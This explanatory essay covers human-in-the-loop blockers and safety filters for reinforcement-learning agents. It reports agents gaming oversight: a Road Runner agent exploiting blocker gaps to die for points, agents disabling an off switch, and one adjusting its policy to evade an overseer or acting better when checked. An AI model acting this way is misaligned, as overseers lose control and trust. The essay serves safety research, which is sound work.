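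A blocker looks only at the screen and the proposed action, so in principle it can protect an agent it was not trained on. This matters in practice because researchers usually try several algorithms on a task, and a reusable blocker means that a person has to do the labelling only once. Saunders and colleagues tested this by taking the Pong blocker, whose training data came from a single A3C agent, and attaching it to three other kinds of agent:

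- A3C agents with different network architectures and training settings.
- A Double DQN agent, which learns in quite a different way.
- A "catastrophe loving" A3C agent, which the researchers had previously trained on a version of Pong that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone.

The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and it did not prevent any of the agents from mastering Pong.

The test with the catastrophe-loving agent is the most demanding, since an agent that seeks the zone presumably tries to enter it far more often than one that has learned to avoid it. The test is still easier than it sounds, because a Pong paddle moves along a single vertical line. There is only one way into the zone, and every agent that takes it produces nearly the same image. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in many places on the screen, one agent got past the blocker.

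The draft in Evans's slides includes a check on what the Pong classifier had learned. The researchers ran it on about 1,000 frames from one game and plotted its score against the paddle's distance from the danger zone. The human overseers had never let the paddle come closer than 20 on the graph's scale, so the classifier needed to block "down" just above 20 and allow it beyond about 23. Below 20 it was extrapolating. It still blocked every "down" there, though its scores fell as the paddle got lower. It also wrongly blocked most "up" moves, which would have taken the paddle out of the zone. This did no harm because the system replaced every blocked action with "up". In a game without such a substitute, the same error might have trapped the agent in the danger zone.

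### How easy were these catastrophes?

Work on other Atari rules gives a rough idea of how easy the two HIRL catastrophes were to avoid. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) wrote 43 safety rules for Atari games and checked them against agents trained with five well-known algorithms. Every agent broke 24 of the rules. They call a rule "shallow" if the agent can always avoid breaking it by acting differently at most ten frames earlier. Both HIRL catastrophes also seem to fit this description. All the agents broke one shallow rule in the game Assault, which was not to overheat the gun, even though following it only requires the agent to stop firing for a moment. Training for a high score therefore does not reliably produce even simple safe behaviour.

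Shallow rules are easy to enforce from outside the agent, though. Giacobbe and Kroening added a shield that runs the game's emulator a few steps ahead and rejects actions that lead to a violation. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent violations of all the simple rules that agents had been breaking. HIRL's result is more impressive because its blocker had to learn from a few hours of human labels, while the shield had a perfect simulator. But HIRL's result is still about the easiest type of catastrophe.

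Learned shields have done much worse on harder rules. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gave an agent a learned model of the game, which it used to predict possible futures and switch to a cautious policy if a violation looked likely. The method was tested on five Atari games, with rules such as not crashing the car in the racing game Enduro. In the fighting game Kung-Fu Master, violations fell from about 427,000 to 11,000 over ten million steps, but in Enduro they fell only from about 168,000 to 132,000. These are single runs, and the method had no human to cover the early stages while its model was still poor, so they don't show that HIRL would have failed as badly. They do show that a learned shield can still allow many violations when danger is hard to recognise at a glance.

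The overseers, Saunders and Sastry, also had an unusual advantage because they had helped design the study and knew exactly what the rules were and what the classifier would need. Even so, and although the game was slowed down, the team had to correct some of the Space Invaders labels. An overseer applying someone else's definition of harm to cases its author had not considered would probably make more mistakes.

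Both kinds of catastrophe occur from the start of play, when the human is still watching. An untrained Pong agent enters the forbidden zone within minutes, so examples for training the blocker were quick to collect. Space Invaders was less convenient because it needed varied starting positions. Neither experiment tested what happens when a new kind of catastrophe first becomes possible after the human has left.

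## Why did the learned blocker fail in Road Runner?

The blocker failed in Road Runner because the agent kept finding new ways to die after the human had stopped labelling, and the game rewarded some of them. About 16 million frames into training, the agent found a kind of death that the blocker didn't recognise and repeated it for the points. A short repair reduced deaths to a fiftieth of the level without oversight, but the goal of HIRL is zero deaths.

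### A game that pays for dying

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs along a scrolling road, always chased by the Coyote. The bird earns points by eating birdseed and by knocking out the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues counted losing a life on Level 1 as a catastrophe. The bird loses lives mainly by touching the Coyote, which it can easily avoid on Level 1 by running away.

Agents still die in Road Runner because dying can earn them more points. If the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where the agent scores more than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. A human player would never get stuck like this, because a human wants to get further in the game. An agent trained only to maximize its score can stay stuck for a long time, because any small change to its play lowers that score.

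Before the HIRL experiments, researchers knew that agents could exploit Road Runner's scoring. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al., 2016) lists Road Runner among eight Atari games in which simple random exploration finds a "score exploit", meaning play that maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) also reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through an exploit that looks very different from human play.

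The reward in Road Runner favours the catastrophe, and only a penalty or a veto can counter it. Saunders and colleagues gave the comparison agent, whose actions were never blocked, a penalty for dying that was 15,000 points larger than the best score an agent achieved without oversight, so dying could never be worthwhile. Even so, its death rate did not appear to be heading for zero, and at random times it got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly and incur the penalty repeatedly.

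The HIRL agent has a different weakness. Once the human has left, the blocker both stops fatal actions and triggers the penalties, so if it misses a fatal action, the agent dies, receives no penalty, and may earn extra points.

### Sixteen million frames

The human overseer labelled about 20,000 frames, and the blocker then took over. At first the agent rarely died. Gaps in the blocker made the death rate jump a few times, but the agent's score fell each time, so it was not exploiting those gaps to score more.

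After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues watched videos of the agent and found that the blocker was still stopping the usual exploit, but the agent had found another. It moved along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. They presume that this position fooled the blocker because it looks unlike other positions. In preliminary experiments, an agent had already found different gaps in an earlier blocker.

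If the Road Runner experiment had ended after ten million frames, the blocker would probably have looked like a near success. In the early draft that Evans reproduces, the Pong blocker stopped every attempted catastrophe over ten million frames, which is shorter than the period in which the Road Runner blocker seemed to work. There are good reasons other than the length of the run to expect Pong to stay safe for longer.

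### What twenty minutes of relabelling achieved

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the blocker. The table gives the average death rates they reported, in the original units and in more familiar ones.

| | Deaths per frame | Deaths per million frames | Frames per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 5,000 | 200 |
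| HIRL, before relabelling | 0.002 | 2,000 | 500 |
| HIRL, after relabelling | 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |

Relabelling reduced deaths by a factor of 20. The factor of 50 that Saunders and colleagues give in their summary compares the repaired blocker with no oversight. Before the repair, HIRL had reduced deaths only by a factor of 2.5 compared with no oversight. The average death rate behind that figure presumably includes the early period, when deaths were rare, which would explain why it is well below the rate the agent reached after finding the corner.

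This is a large benefit for 20 minutes of work, which added about 7 percent to the 4.5 hours the overseer had already spent. A few wrong labels can do a lot of damage because the example weighting gave each of the rare blocked frames a large influence on what the classifier learned.

It is also somewhat puzzling that the repair helped, because it corrected old labels without adding new frames, and the blocker had failed in a place that looked unlike its training frames. Cleaner labels may have taught the blocker something more general about the Coyote that also applied in the corner. But the researchers don't report whether the repaired blocker recognised the corner, or how the agent died in the remaining 100 deaths per million frames. Those deaths may include new exploits, or they may just come from scattered errors.

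We also can't calculate the blocker's miss rate from the table. A drop from 5,000 deaths to 100 would mean that the blocker misses 2 percent of fatal actions only if both agents attempted them equally often. A HIRL agent may attempt fewer because it has received penalties for them, or more because it survives each veto and can immediately make the same mistake again.

### Why a fixed blocker gets worse

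The blocker learned from the agent's first few hours of play and then had to judge an agent that played differently. Such a difference between the cases a classifier trains on and those it meets later is known as distribution shift. Its effect is easiest to see if we divide fatal actions into kinds. Let $m_k$ be the blocker's miss rate for kind $k$, and let $d_t(k)$ be the share of attempted fatal actions that are of kind $k$ at time $t$. The overall miss rate is

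$$m_t = \sum_k d_t(k)\, m_k.$$

The blocker doesn't change after training, so each miss rate $m_k$ is fixed, but the share of fatal attempts of each kind can change a lot. Suppose the blocker misses 0.1 percent of ordinary collisions with the Coyote and 90 percent of collisions in the corner. If one fatal attempt in a hundred happens in the corner, the overall miss rate is about 1 percent. If half do, it is about 45 percent.

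The shares can shift this way even if the agent gains nothing from the blocker's mistakes, because learning first removes the easy failures, which are often the ones the classifier recognises. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, measured this effect with a simulated robot arm that learned to put a cube in a tray while a fixed vision-language model (a model that interprets both images and text) judged the results. The model did not influence training, which used only successes that the simulator had confirmed. The robot's success rate rose from 66.8 to 97.0 percent. In one type of failure, the robot was still holding the cube when it should have let go. The model wrongly judged 31.1 percent of these failures to be successes before training and 50.0 percent after. But undetected failures of this type fell from 5.0 to 0.9 percent of all attempts,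 because the robot failed much less often.

In Road Runner the number of missed catastrophes went up, because the reward made some of them more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, explain how this happens with a standard formula for a policy that maximises reward but pays a price for moving away from its starting point. If the starting policy produces outcome $x$ with probability $p_0(x)$, and that outcome earns reward $r(x)$, the best policy produces it with probability

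$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

A small $\beta$ means a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Suppose an agent earns 10 for an ordinary stretch of play and 14 for a stretch that ends in an unblocked death, and that it starts out dying this way once in 1,000 stretches. Training raises the share of such deaths to about 5 percent with $\beta = 1$, and to about 75 percent with $\beta = 0.5$. Deaths that the blocker catches earn a large penalty instead, and they practically disappear. The Road Runner agent had no penalty for moving away from its starting policy, so the formula is only a rough guide to its behaviour. But the direction is the same, in that training gets rid of the deaths that the blocker recognises and increases the ones that it misses and the game rewards.

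Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as performing a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a classifier go wrong. The agent has no information about the blocker's weaknesses. It can still find them by trying many things and repeating whatever earns reward, because it plays far more of the game than the overseer saw. If the agent stumbles on an odd way of dying once in ten million frames on average, it has about an 80 percent chance of doing so within 16 million frames. The chance that the same event appeared in the overseer's 20,000 frames is about 0.2 percent.

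The blocker's design may have made the problem worse. Its filters detect the same patterns across the screen, but the later layers have separate weights for different parts of the image, and the network has no pooling layers to merge information from neighbouring positions. The blocker therefore might not have applied what it learned about the Coyote in the middle of the road when the Coyote was in the corner.

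### Why Pong was different, and the nearest unblocked strategy

The Pong blocker stopped every catastrophe for two reasons. There was only one way into the forbidden zone, so the overseer's first few hours covered practically everything that could go wrong. Entering the zone also earns no points in ordinary Pong, so if the blocker had let the paddle through once, the agent would have had no incentive to do it again.

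Even the "catastrophe-loving" agent, which had previously earned rewards for entering the zone, seems to have received only the ordinary Pong rewards during the blocker test, plus a penalty for each blocked attempt. The test therefore doesn't show how well the Pong blocker would work against an agent that earns rewards from the blocker's mistakes throughout training.

The Road Runner failure is an example of a more general problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, predicts that if designers forbid an agent's preferred course of action, the agent will tend to pick the most similar one that they have not forbidden. In its main example, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin. Each penalty the programmers add works only until the AI becomes able to think of a way around it. The AI turns to cocaine, then looks for a drug the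 programmers have not penalized, and later considers paying humans to administer the heroin.

The prediction depends on three conditions. The agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, the environment is too complex for anyone to list all the alternatives, and the designers can't define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because no other square is almost the centre. Pong is nearly as simple. Road Runner meets all three, at least as HIRL used it. The agent was searching for ways to score points, the bird and the Coyote could meet in many places, and the blocker could identify fatal actions only approximately.

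HIRL comes close to the design "maximise this, except for these bad cases", because the agent maximises the game score and the blocker supplies the exceptions. A commenter on the article thought this design so clearly doomed that sensible people wouldn't build it, and so doubted that the problem would matter much in practice. The blocker does have an advantage over a written list of exceptions, because a classifier can generalise from examples to cases that nobody wrote down. In Road Runner, it generalised well enough to stop the usual exploit but not the next one the agent found.

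Arbital recommends that designers permit only strategies they know to be good, rather than forbid those they know to be bad. A blocker built this way would stop any action that didn't resemble those the overseer had allowed, and would probably have kept the bird out of the corner. But it might also have kept the bird out of Level 2, which the overseer had never seen either, and an agent restricted to familiar actions can't learn much.

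### Similar failures in newer classifiers

Much larger classifiers have the same weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a robot to open a drawer, using a learned model that scored camera images of its attempts. The model passed the two checks that engineers usually rely on. Before training, it separated successes from failures well, and during training the robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points. But one kind of failure, which the model scored too generously, also rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers trained the robot on the simulator's true record of success instead, only successes increased. They saw the same pattern with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

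More generally, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works during training. They also found that systematic errors do more harm than random errors, even when the random errors are more frequent.

Learned safety filters can have a related problem before any optimisation starts. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that such a filter is often trained on the experience of a cautious backup policy, but is then used to evaluate the actions of a policy pursuing a task, and those actions hardly ever appear in its training data. HIRL at least trained its blocker on the agent it would later supervise, though on a much earlier version.

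### Calling the human back

One remedy is to bring the overseer back when the agent faces something new. In a game with many rooms, for example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that the overseer could rest while the agent is in familiar rooms and return when it is about to enter a new one. If the task can wait, the system could also block any unfamiliar action and let a person review it later.

Later work on robots supports updating a classifier during training. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, note that a classifier with 95 percent precision in advance testing can still make many mistakes in live training. In their system, a person corrects the classifier's labels with a foot pedal, and the classifier retrains on every correction. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning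 for Generalist Robot Policies*, periodically update a reward model on the robot's latest attempts. Under unfamiliar conditions, this improved success by 15 to 20 percent compared with a fixed model. *FAITH* (2026) keeps training a safety filter as the task policy changes and stores earlier unsafe cases so that the filter still recognizes them, but it offers no guarantee for the filter.

All three systems learn from mistakes that have already happened. A robot that receives the wrong reward for dropping a cube can try again, but HIRL has to prevent even the first death. The person must therefore return before the blocker fails, so something has to detect new situations. Saunders and colleagues say this detector must have no false negatives, meaning it must either block every new kind of catastrophe or make sure a person is watching. The blocker itself failed to meet an equally strict standard.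 Detecting novelty may be easier than detecting danger, since it doesn't require knowing what the danger looks like. But an improving agent constantly reaches new situations, most of them harmless, and a sensitive detector would call the person back repeatedly.

Another approach is to reweight the old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains a language model's reward model at intervals during training, giving more weight to the old examples that the current policy would be more likely to produce. This clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. It would help in Road Runner only if some of the overseer's frames resembled the corner, because otherwise there would be no relevant examples to give more weight to.

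### Red teaming the blocker

The HIRL researchers also propose red teaming, in which people deliberately construct dangerous examples that the blocker is likely to get wrong, train the blocker on them, and repeat the process. For a car, the team could stage dangerous driving on a closed track or in a realistic simulator. It could also stage catastrophes that the agent would not reach until much later in training, so the blocker would already be trained on them when it took over from the human.

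*PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots by physically guiding them, includes a modest version of this. Before training, the researchers collect about 4,500 labelled images for a classifier that recognises success. They deliberately include near misses, such as a partly inserted computer memory module, and report that these make the classifier considerably more reliable.

The people who build a classifier can anticipate a half-inserted memory module, but they would be less likely to think of a bird that walks to the corner of the screen and waits to die, because no human player would do that. A red team can test only the failures its members think of. A program could search more widely, and Saunders and colleagues mention training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, though this requires a simulator in which the catastrophes look like the real ones. The Road Runner experiment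 was in effect accidental red teaming, because the agent found a flaw and the researchers then repaired the blocker. That was acceptable only because the deaths happened in a video game.

### Recording why an action was blocked

In HIRL, a label records only whether the overseer blocked an action. Saunders and colleagues propose also recording why the action was catastrophic, for example that the Road Runner was about to touch the Coyote. With this information, a classifier might learn the actual danger from a few examples, instead of a screen feature that happened to appear with it.

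The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* has a similar aim. In its example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and receives a rule against breaking white vases, then breaks a blue one, and so on. The post proposes that the robot should work out the general rule behind these specific ones. One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the rule we want is also the simplest one that fits the examples. The author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post.

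Writing explanations may not take long, since only the blocked actions need them. At ten seconds each, explaining the 120 catastrophes in Pong would have taken 20 minutes. The harder problem is that an explanation covers only the frames the overseer attaches it to. The blocker must still recognise "about to touch the Coyote" in a part of the screen where it has never seen this happen. Saunders and colleagues did not test whether explanations would help with that.

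### Removing the reward for dying

In Road Runner, changing the reward might have been easier than perfecting the blocker. Atari researchers often treat the loss of a life as the end of an episode, so that the agent's learning ignores any points it earns afterwards. The HIRL agent in Space Invaders was trained this way. In Road Runner, the same setting should remove the benefit of replaying Level 1, so the agent would have no reason to seek out the blocker's mistakes. This solution is available only because researchers already knew why dying increased the agent's score. On a new task, the designers may not discover which harmful actions increase reward until the agent has started to take them.

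## What does the agent learn from being blocked, and can the blocker be removed?

An agent learns very little from vetoes alone, because a blocked action has no bad consequences. HIRL therefore attaches a penalty to each veto, and in Pong the agent learned to propose far fewer catastrophic actions. It never stopped completely, so the blocker had to stay. Later researchers have switched off a safety filter after training, with fair success, but the agents still failed several times in every hundred tests.

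### Attempted catastrophes in Pong

Long after it had mastered Pong, the HIRL agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in every 100 episodes, and the blocker stopped it each time. Saunders and colleagues counted these attempts to estimate how many catastrophes the agent would have caused without a blocker. The estimate is rough. A blocked agent can immediately try again, which inflates the count. The count could also be too low, because without the blocker the paddle would enter a part of the screen where the agent has never played, and it might stay there.

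The attempts could have come from chance. The agent's policy was stochastic, meaning that it drew each action at random from a set of probabilities, so even a well-trained agent would occasionally take a bad action. The attempts could also have come from continued training, if new updates were eroding what the agent had learned about the zone. To find out, the researchers tested four versions of the trained agent. In some, they made the policy deterministic, so that it always took its most probable action. In some, they set the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, to zero.

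| Policy | Still learning? | Attempts per episode (standard error) | Episodes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Yes | 0.012 (0.004) | about 80 |
| Deterministic | Yes | 0.079 (0.017) | about 13 |
| Stochastic | No | 0.003 (0.001) | about 330 |
| Deterministic | No | 0 (0) | none observed |

Most of the attempts came from continued training, and the rest came from chance. When learning stopped, the stochastic agent's attempts fell to a quarter and the deterministic agent's ended altogether. While it was still learning, the deterministic agent made over six times as many attempts as the stochastic agent. It would have made fewer if random draws had been the main cause.

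The deterministic agent may have done worse because it always takes its top-ranked action, even when the ranking is wrong. Suppose an update leaves "down" as the most probable action just above the zone, with a probability of 0.4. A stochastic agent will then choose it on about two frames in five, while a deterministic agent will choose it on every frame until another update corrects the ranking.

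The researchers also tracked the probability that the ordinary agent assigned to a catastrophic action after mastering the game. It kept moving between $10^{-9}$, at which the agent would practically never try the action, and 0.3, at which it would have about an even chance of trying it within two frames.

These swings make the zero in the table less reassuring. If training stopped at a bad moment, the network would keep its bad ranking permanently. Anyone who wanted to end training and remove the blocker would first have to test that particular version of the network with the blocker still on.

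### Why the penalty wears off

Saunders and colleagues attribute the Pong agent's attempts at catastrophe to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. The agent updated its network every 20 steps and kept no store of older steps. Once it was attempting a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, roughly 5,000 updates in a row contained no penalty. These updates changed weights that the network also used near the forbidden zone, so learning to return the ball better could also make "down" more likely there.

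As the agent gets better at avoiding the zone, it receives fewer penalties that remind it to stay out. Under HIRL these reminders are harmless, because the agent is penalized without entering the zone. The comparison agent, which was penalized but never blocked, got a reminder only when it caused a catastrophe.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described this cycle in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network for Q-learning. They compare it to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember that this is bad. A DQN draws its training examples from a replay buffer of past experience, but the buffer has a limited size, so accidents eventually drop out of it. A bigger buffer only delays the problem, because accidents make up an ever smaller share of the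 examples. An agent that stores its estimates in a table doesn't forget in this way, because updating one entry doesn't change the others.

To show how easily this happens, the researchers built a toy game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, and its position is a number between 0 and 1. Each move shifts it left or right by 0.01, plus some noise, and the reward at each step equals its position. Going past either end is fatal. A simple solution is to go right when low on the hill and left when near the top. A DQN learned a good policy quickly, but with further training it degraded to always moving right, which kills a player starting from the middle of the hill in about 50 steps.

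Their remedy is a second network, the fear model $F$, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each death, the states within that radius go into a store of dangerous states, and the earlier ones go into a store of safe states. Every training batch for $F$ draws half its examples from each store, so the rare dangerous states never get crowded out. The agent then subtracts the fear from its learning target:

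$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Training the ordinary DQN more often on remembered catastrophes did not help, which suggests that the penalty has to cover the states leading up to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

The radius also matters. In Cart-Pole, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, some agents trained with a short radius survived for millions of steps, while others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only for the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. The researchers settled on a radius of 20.

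Fear improved scores in all three Atari games tested. It also reduced deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that Seaquest may strongly reward trading lives for points. The agent in Road Runner made that trade.

They also prove a limit on how much the penalty can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy is in dangerous states at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, then the best policy under the penalty loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward per step. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.005. The bound is much weaker for tasks such as shaving a customer, where even the best policy stays close to danger.

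A fear model learns from catastrophes that have happened, so it could not replace HIRL's blocker. Both have the advantage of storing information about danger outside the network that learns the task. Training the agent can't erase what HIRL's blocker has learned, because the blocker's weights stay fixed.

### Proposed actions and executed actions

Forgetting explains why penalties wear off. A separate question is what agents learn from the vetoes themselves. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study it with an extension of the Markov decision process, which they call a Modified-Action Markov Decision Process:

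$$\widetilde{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, P_A, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$$

The new element, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, is the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. If nothing interferes, it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. For a blocker that always substitutes a safe action $a^*$, it becomes

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the blocker stops } a \\ \pi(a^* \mid s) + \sum_{b \text{ blocked}} \pi(b \mid s) & \text{if } a = a^* \\ \pi(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

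Suppose the Pong agent is just above the forbidden zone and chooses "up" with probability 0.5, "stay" with 0.2 and "down" with 0.3. If the blocker replaces "down" with "up", the game receives "up" with probability 0.8, "stay" with 0.2 and never "down".

In their analysis, the agent sees which action the environment received and learns from that action, with no penalty for being blocked. Learning algorithms that agree in an ordinary environment behave very differently here because they solve different equations.

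Q-learning looks for estimates that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

$P_A$ does not appear in this equation, which uses the best action in the next state whether or not a blocker would allow it. The equation therefore has the same solution with or without blocking, and Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody interfered.

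Sarsa, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that comes next. With a blocker, "the action that comes next" can mean two things. In the version that Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, it is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and the agent ends up ignoring the blocker just as Q-learning does. In Empirical Sarsa, it is the action that the environment actually receives:

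$$Q(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')}\, Q(s',a')$$

States in which the blocker often intervenes now get lower values, so the agent steers away from them. But it still chooses its current action as if that action were certain to go through. This combination can be inconsistent, and in some environments the equations have no solution, so the algorithm's convergence proof does not apply there.

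Other methods skip these equations and simply search for the policy with the highest total reward:

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and build on the ones that score best, work this way. Blocking affects a variant's total score, so the search takes full account of blocking, including any way around it.

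An invented example shows the difference. A delivery robot has to choose between two streets. On the unwatched street it always earns 5. On the watched street, driving fast earns 10 and driving slowly earns 2, but an overseer makes the robot drive slowly if its policy would choose "fast" more than half the time. If we leave out discounting, the methods behave as follows:

- Q-learning, once it has found out what fast driving earns, values the watched street at 10. It goes there, tries to drive fast, and earns 2 every time.
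- Virtual Sarsa does the same.
- Empirical Sarsa learns that the watched street really yields 2, and takes the unwatched one for 5.
- A reward maximiser takes the watched street and drives fast exactly half the time. The overseer never steps in, and it earns 6 on average.

Empirical Sarsa avoids oversight by going where there is none. The reward maximiser can do that too, and can also adjust its policy to get past the check.

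### An off switch and a bottle of whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested all four methods on two small grid worlds that earlier researchers had designed. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal, unless the agent first makes a detour to press a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards many of the agent's moves become random, which makes the goal harder to reach. After 100 million training steps, the agents behaved like this:

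| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No method did the right thing in both worlds. An agent that ignores changes to its actions will leave the off switch alone, but for the same reason it won't protect itself from the whisky. Virtual Sarsa was the least stable of the four, and individual runs sometimes switched between strategies, probably because the learning rate stayed fixed.

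*AI Safety Gridworlds* proposed that whether an agent ignores the switch depends on whether its algorithm is off-policy or on-policy. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning evaluate a policy other than the one they follow, while on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa evaluate the one they follow. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignored the switch, so this explanation fails.

In a further test, the evolution strategy also learned to behave better while a supervisor was checking it than when it acted for real.

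### Which action should the agent learn from?

These results suggest that an agent that does not resist its blocker can be built by using Q-learning and having the agent learn from the executed actions. However, such an agent hasn't learned to be safe on its own. The delivery robot that used Q-learning, for example, would still try to drive fast on the watched street, and it would succeed as soon as the overseer left.

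Even this assumes that the agent knows what the catastrophic actions do. The convergence proof requires every action to reach the environment repeatedly in every state. A perfect blocker never lets a catastrophic action through, so the estimate for that action stays at its initial value, or at whatever the network generalizes from similar cases. The agent may therefore prefer or avoid the action for reasons unrelated to the danger.

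In HIRL, by contrast, the agent learns from the action it proposed and what happened next, so the blocker becomes part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning does take account of interventions if it learns from the action before it was modified. A HIRL agent can therefore learn which proposals bring penalties. For the same reason, it can exploit the blocker's mistakes, as the Road Runner agent did in the corner of the screen. Langlois and Everitt mention that failure as a reason to study how agents react to a filter.

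The penalty does most of the teaching in HIRL. Just above the forbidden zone in Pong, the game moves the paddle up whether the agent proposes "up" or "down". Without a penalty, both proposals lead to the same reward and the same next state $s'$, so they have the same value:

$$Q(s, \text{down}) = \mathcal{R}(s, \text{up}) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') = Q(s, \text{up})$$

If the agent receives the ordinary reward when "down" is blocked, it has no reason to prefer "up" to "down". HIRL replaces that reward with a penalty $r^*$, which lowers the value of "down" below that of "up" by $\mathcal{R}(s,\text{up}) - r^*$, so the agent learns to propose "up".

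Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, describe the same problem for robots with continuous actions, such as steering angles. When a filter replaces every unsafe action with the same safe one, the agent can't tell a slightly unsafe proposal from a terrible one. Their solution is to blend the agent's action with that of a trusted safe policy,

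$$\tilde{a} = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{agent}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{safe}},$$

and to raise $\lambda$ towards 1 as the risk grows. Suppose the agent wants to steer 10 degrees left, the safe policy would steer 20 degrees right, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The car steers 5 degrees right. Had the agent proposed 6 degrees left, the car would have steered 7 degrees right, so a better proposal still makes a visible difference. Blending also dampens exploration, because at $\lambda = 0.5$ the variance of the random part of the agent's actions falls to a quarter. In simulated control tasks, Cao and colleagues matched standard filters on safety, and they also trained a physical cart-pole. The method needs a safe policy that covers every state, though, and actions that make sense when averaged. There is nothing useful halfway between "fire" and "don't fire".

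### Switching the filter off after training

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the filter is removed. The agent had to cross a flat area to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter uses a control barrier function, a formula $h$ that is positive in safe positions and zero at the boundary of danger. Here $h$ was the gap between the agent and the nearest obstacle or wall, and the filter let that gap close at a rate of at most $\alpha h$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, an agent 2 metres from a wall may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and an agent half a metre away at up to 0.5 metres per second. If the agent proposes a velocity that breaks the limit, the filter makes the smallest correction that brings the velocity within the limit.

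In some versions the agent also received a penalty. One part of the penalty grew with how far the agent's proposal exceeded the limit, and another part, at most 1 before scaling, grew with the size of the filter's correction. The table shows how often each agent reached the goal in 1,000 random test layouts.

| Training method | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no extra penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
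| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Extra penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and extra penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent that trained only with the filter did very well with it, but did worse without it than an agent that never had one. It had probably learned to head straight for the goal and let the filter steer it around obstacles. It had also never hit anything during training, so it learned nothing from the ordinary collision penalty.

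Adding the penalty fixed most of this, but the agent trained with both the filter and the penalty still failed 73 of the 1,000 tests without the filter. The filter seems to have added little to its final skill, since the agent trained with only the penalty did almost as well, and with 1,000 tests a gap of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the agent's movement, the gap in success rates widened to 91.7 against 87.6 percent, which is probably a real difference. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning.

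Yang and colleagues also used both parts to train a humanoid robot, which then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Switching the filter off was useful there because noisy sensors make it hard for a filter to locate the robot precisely.

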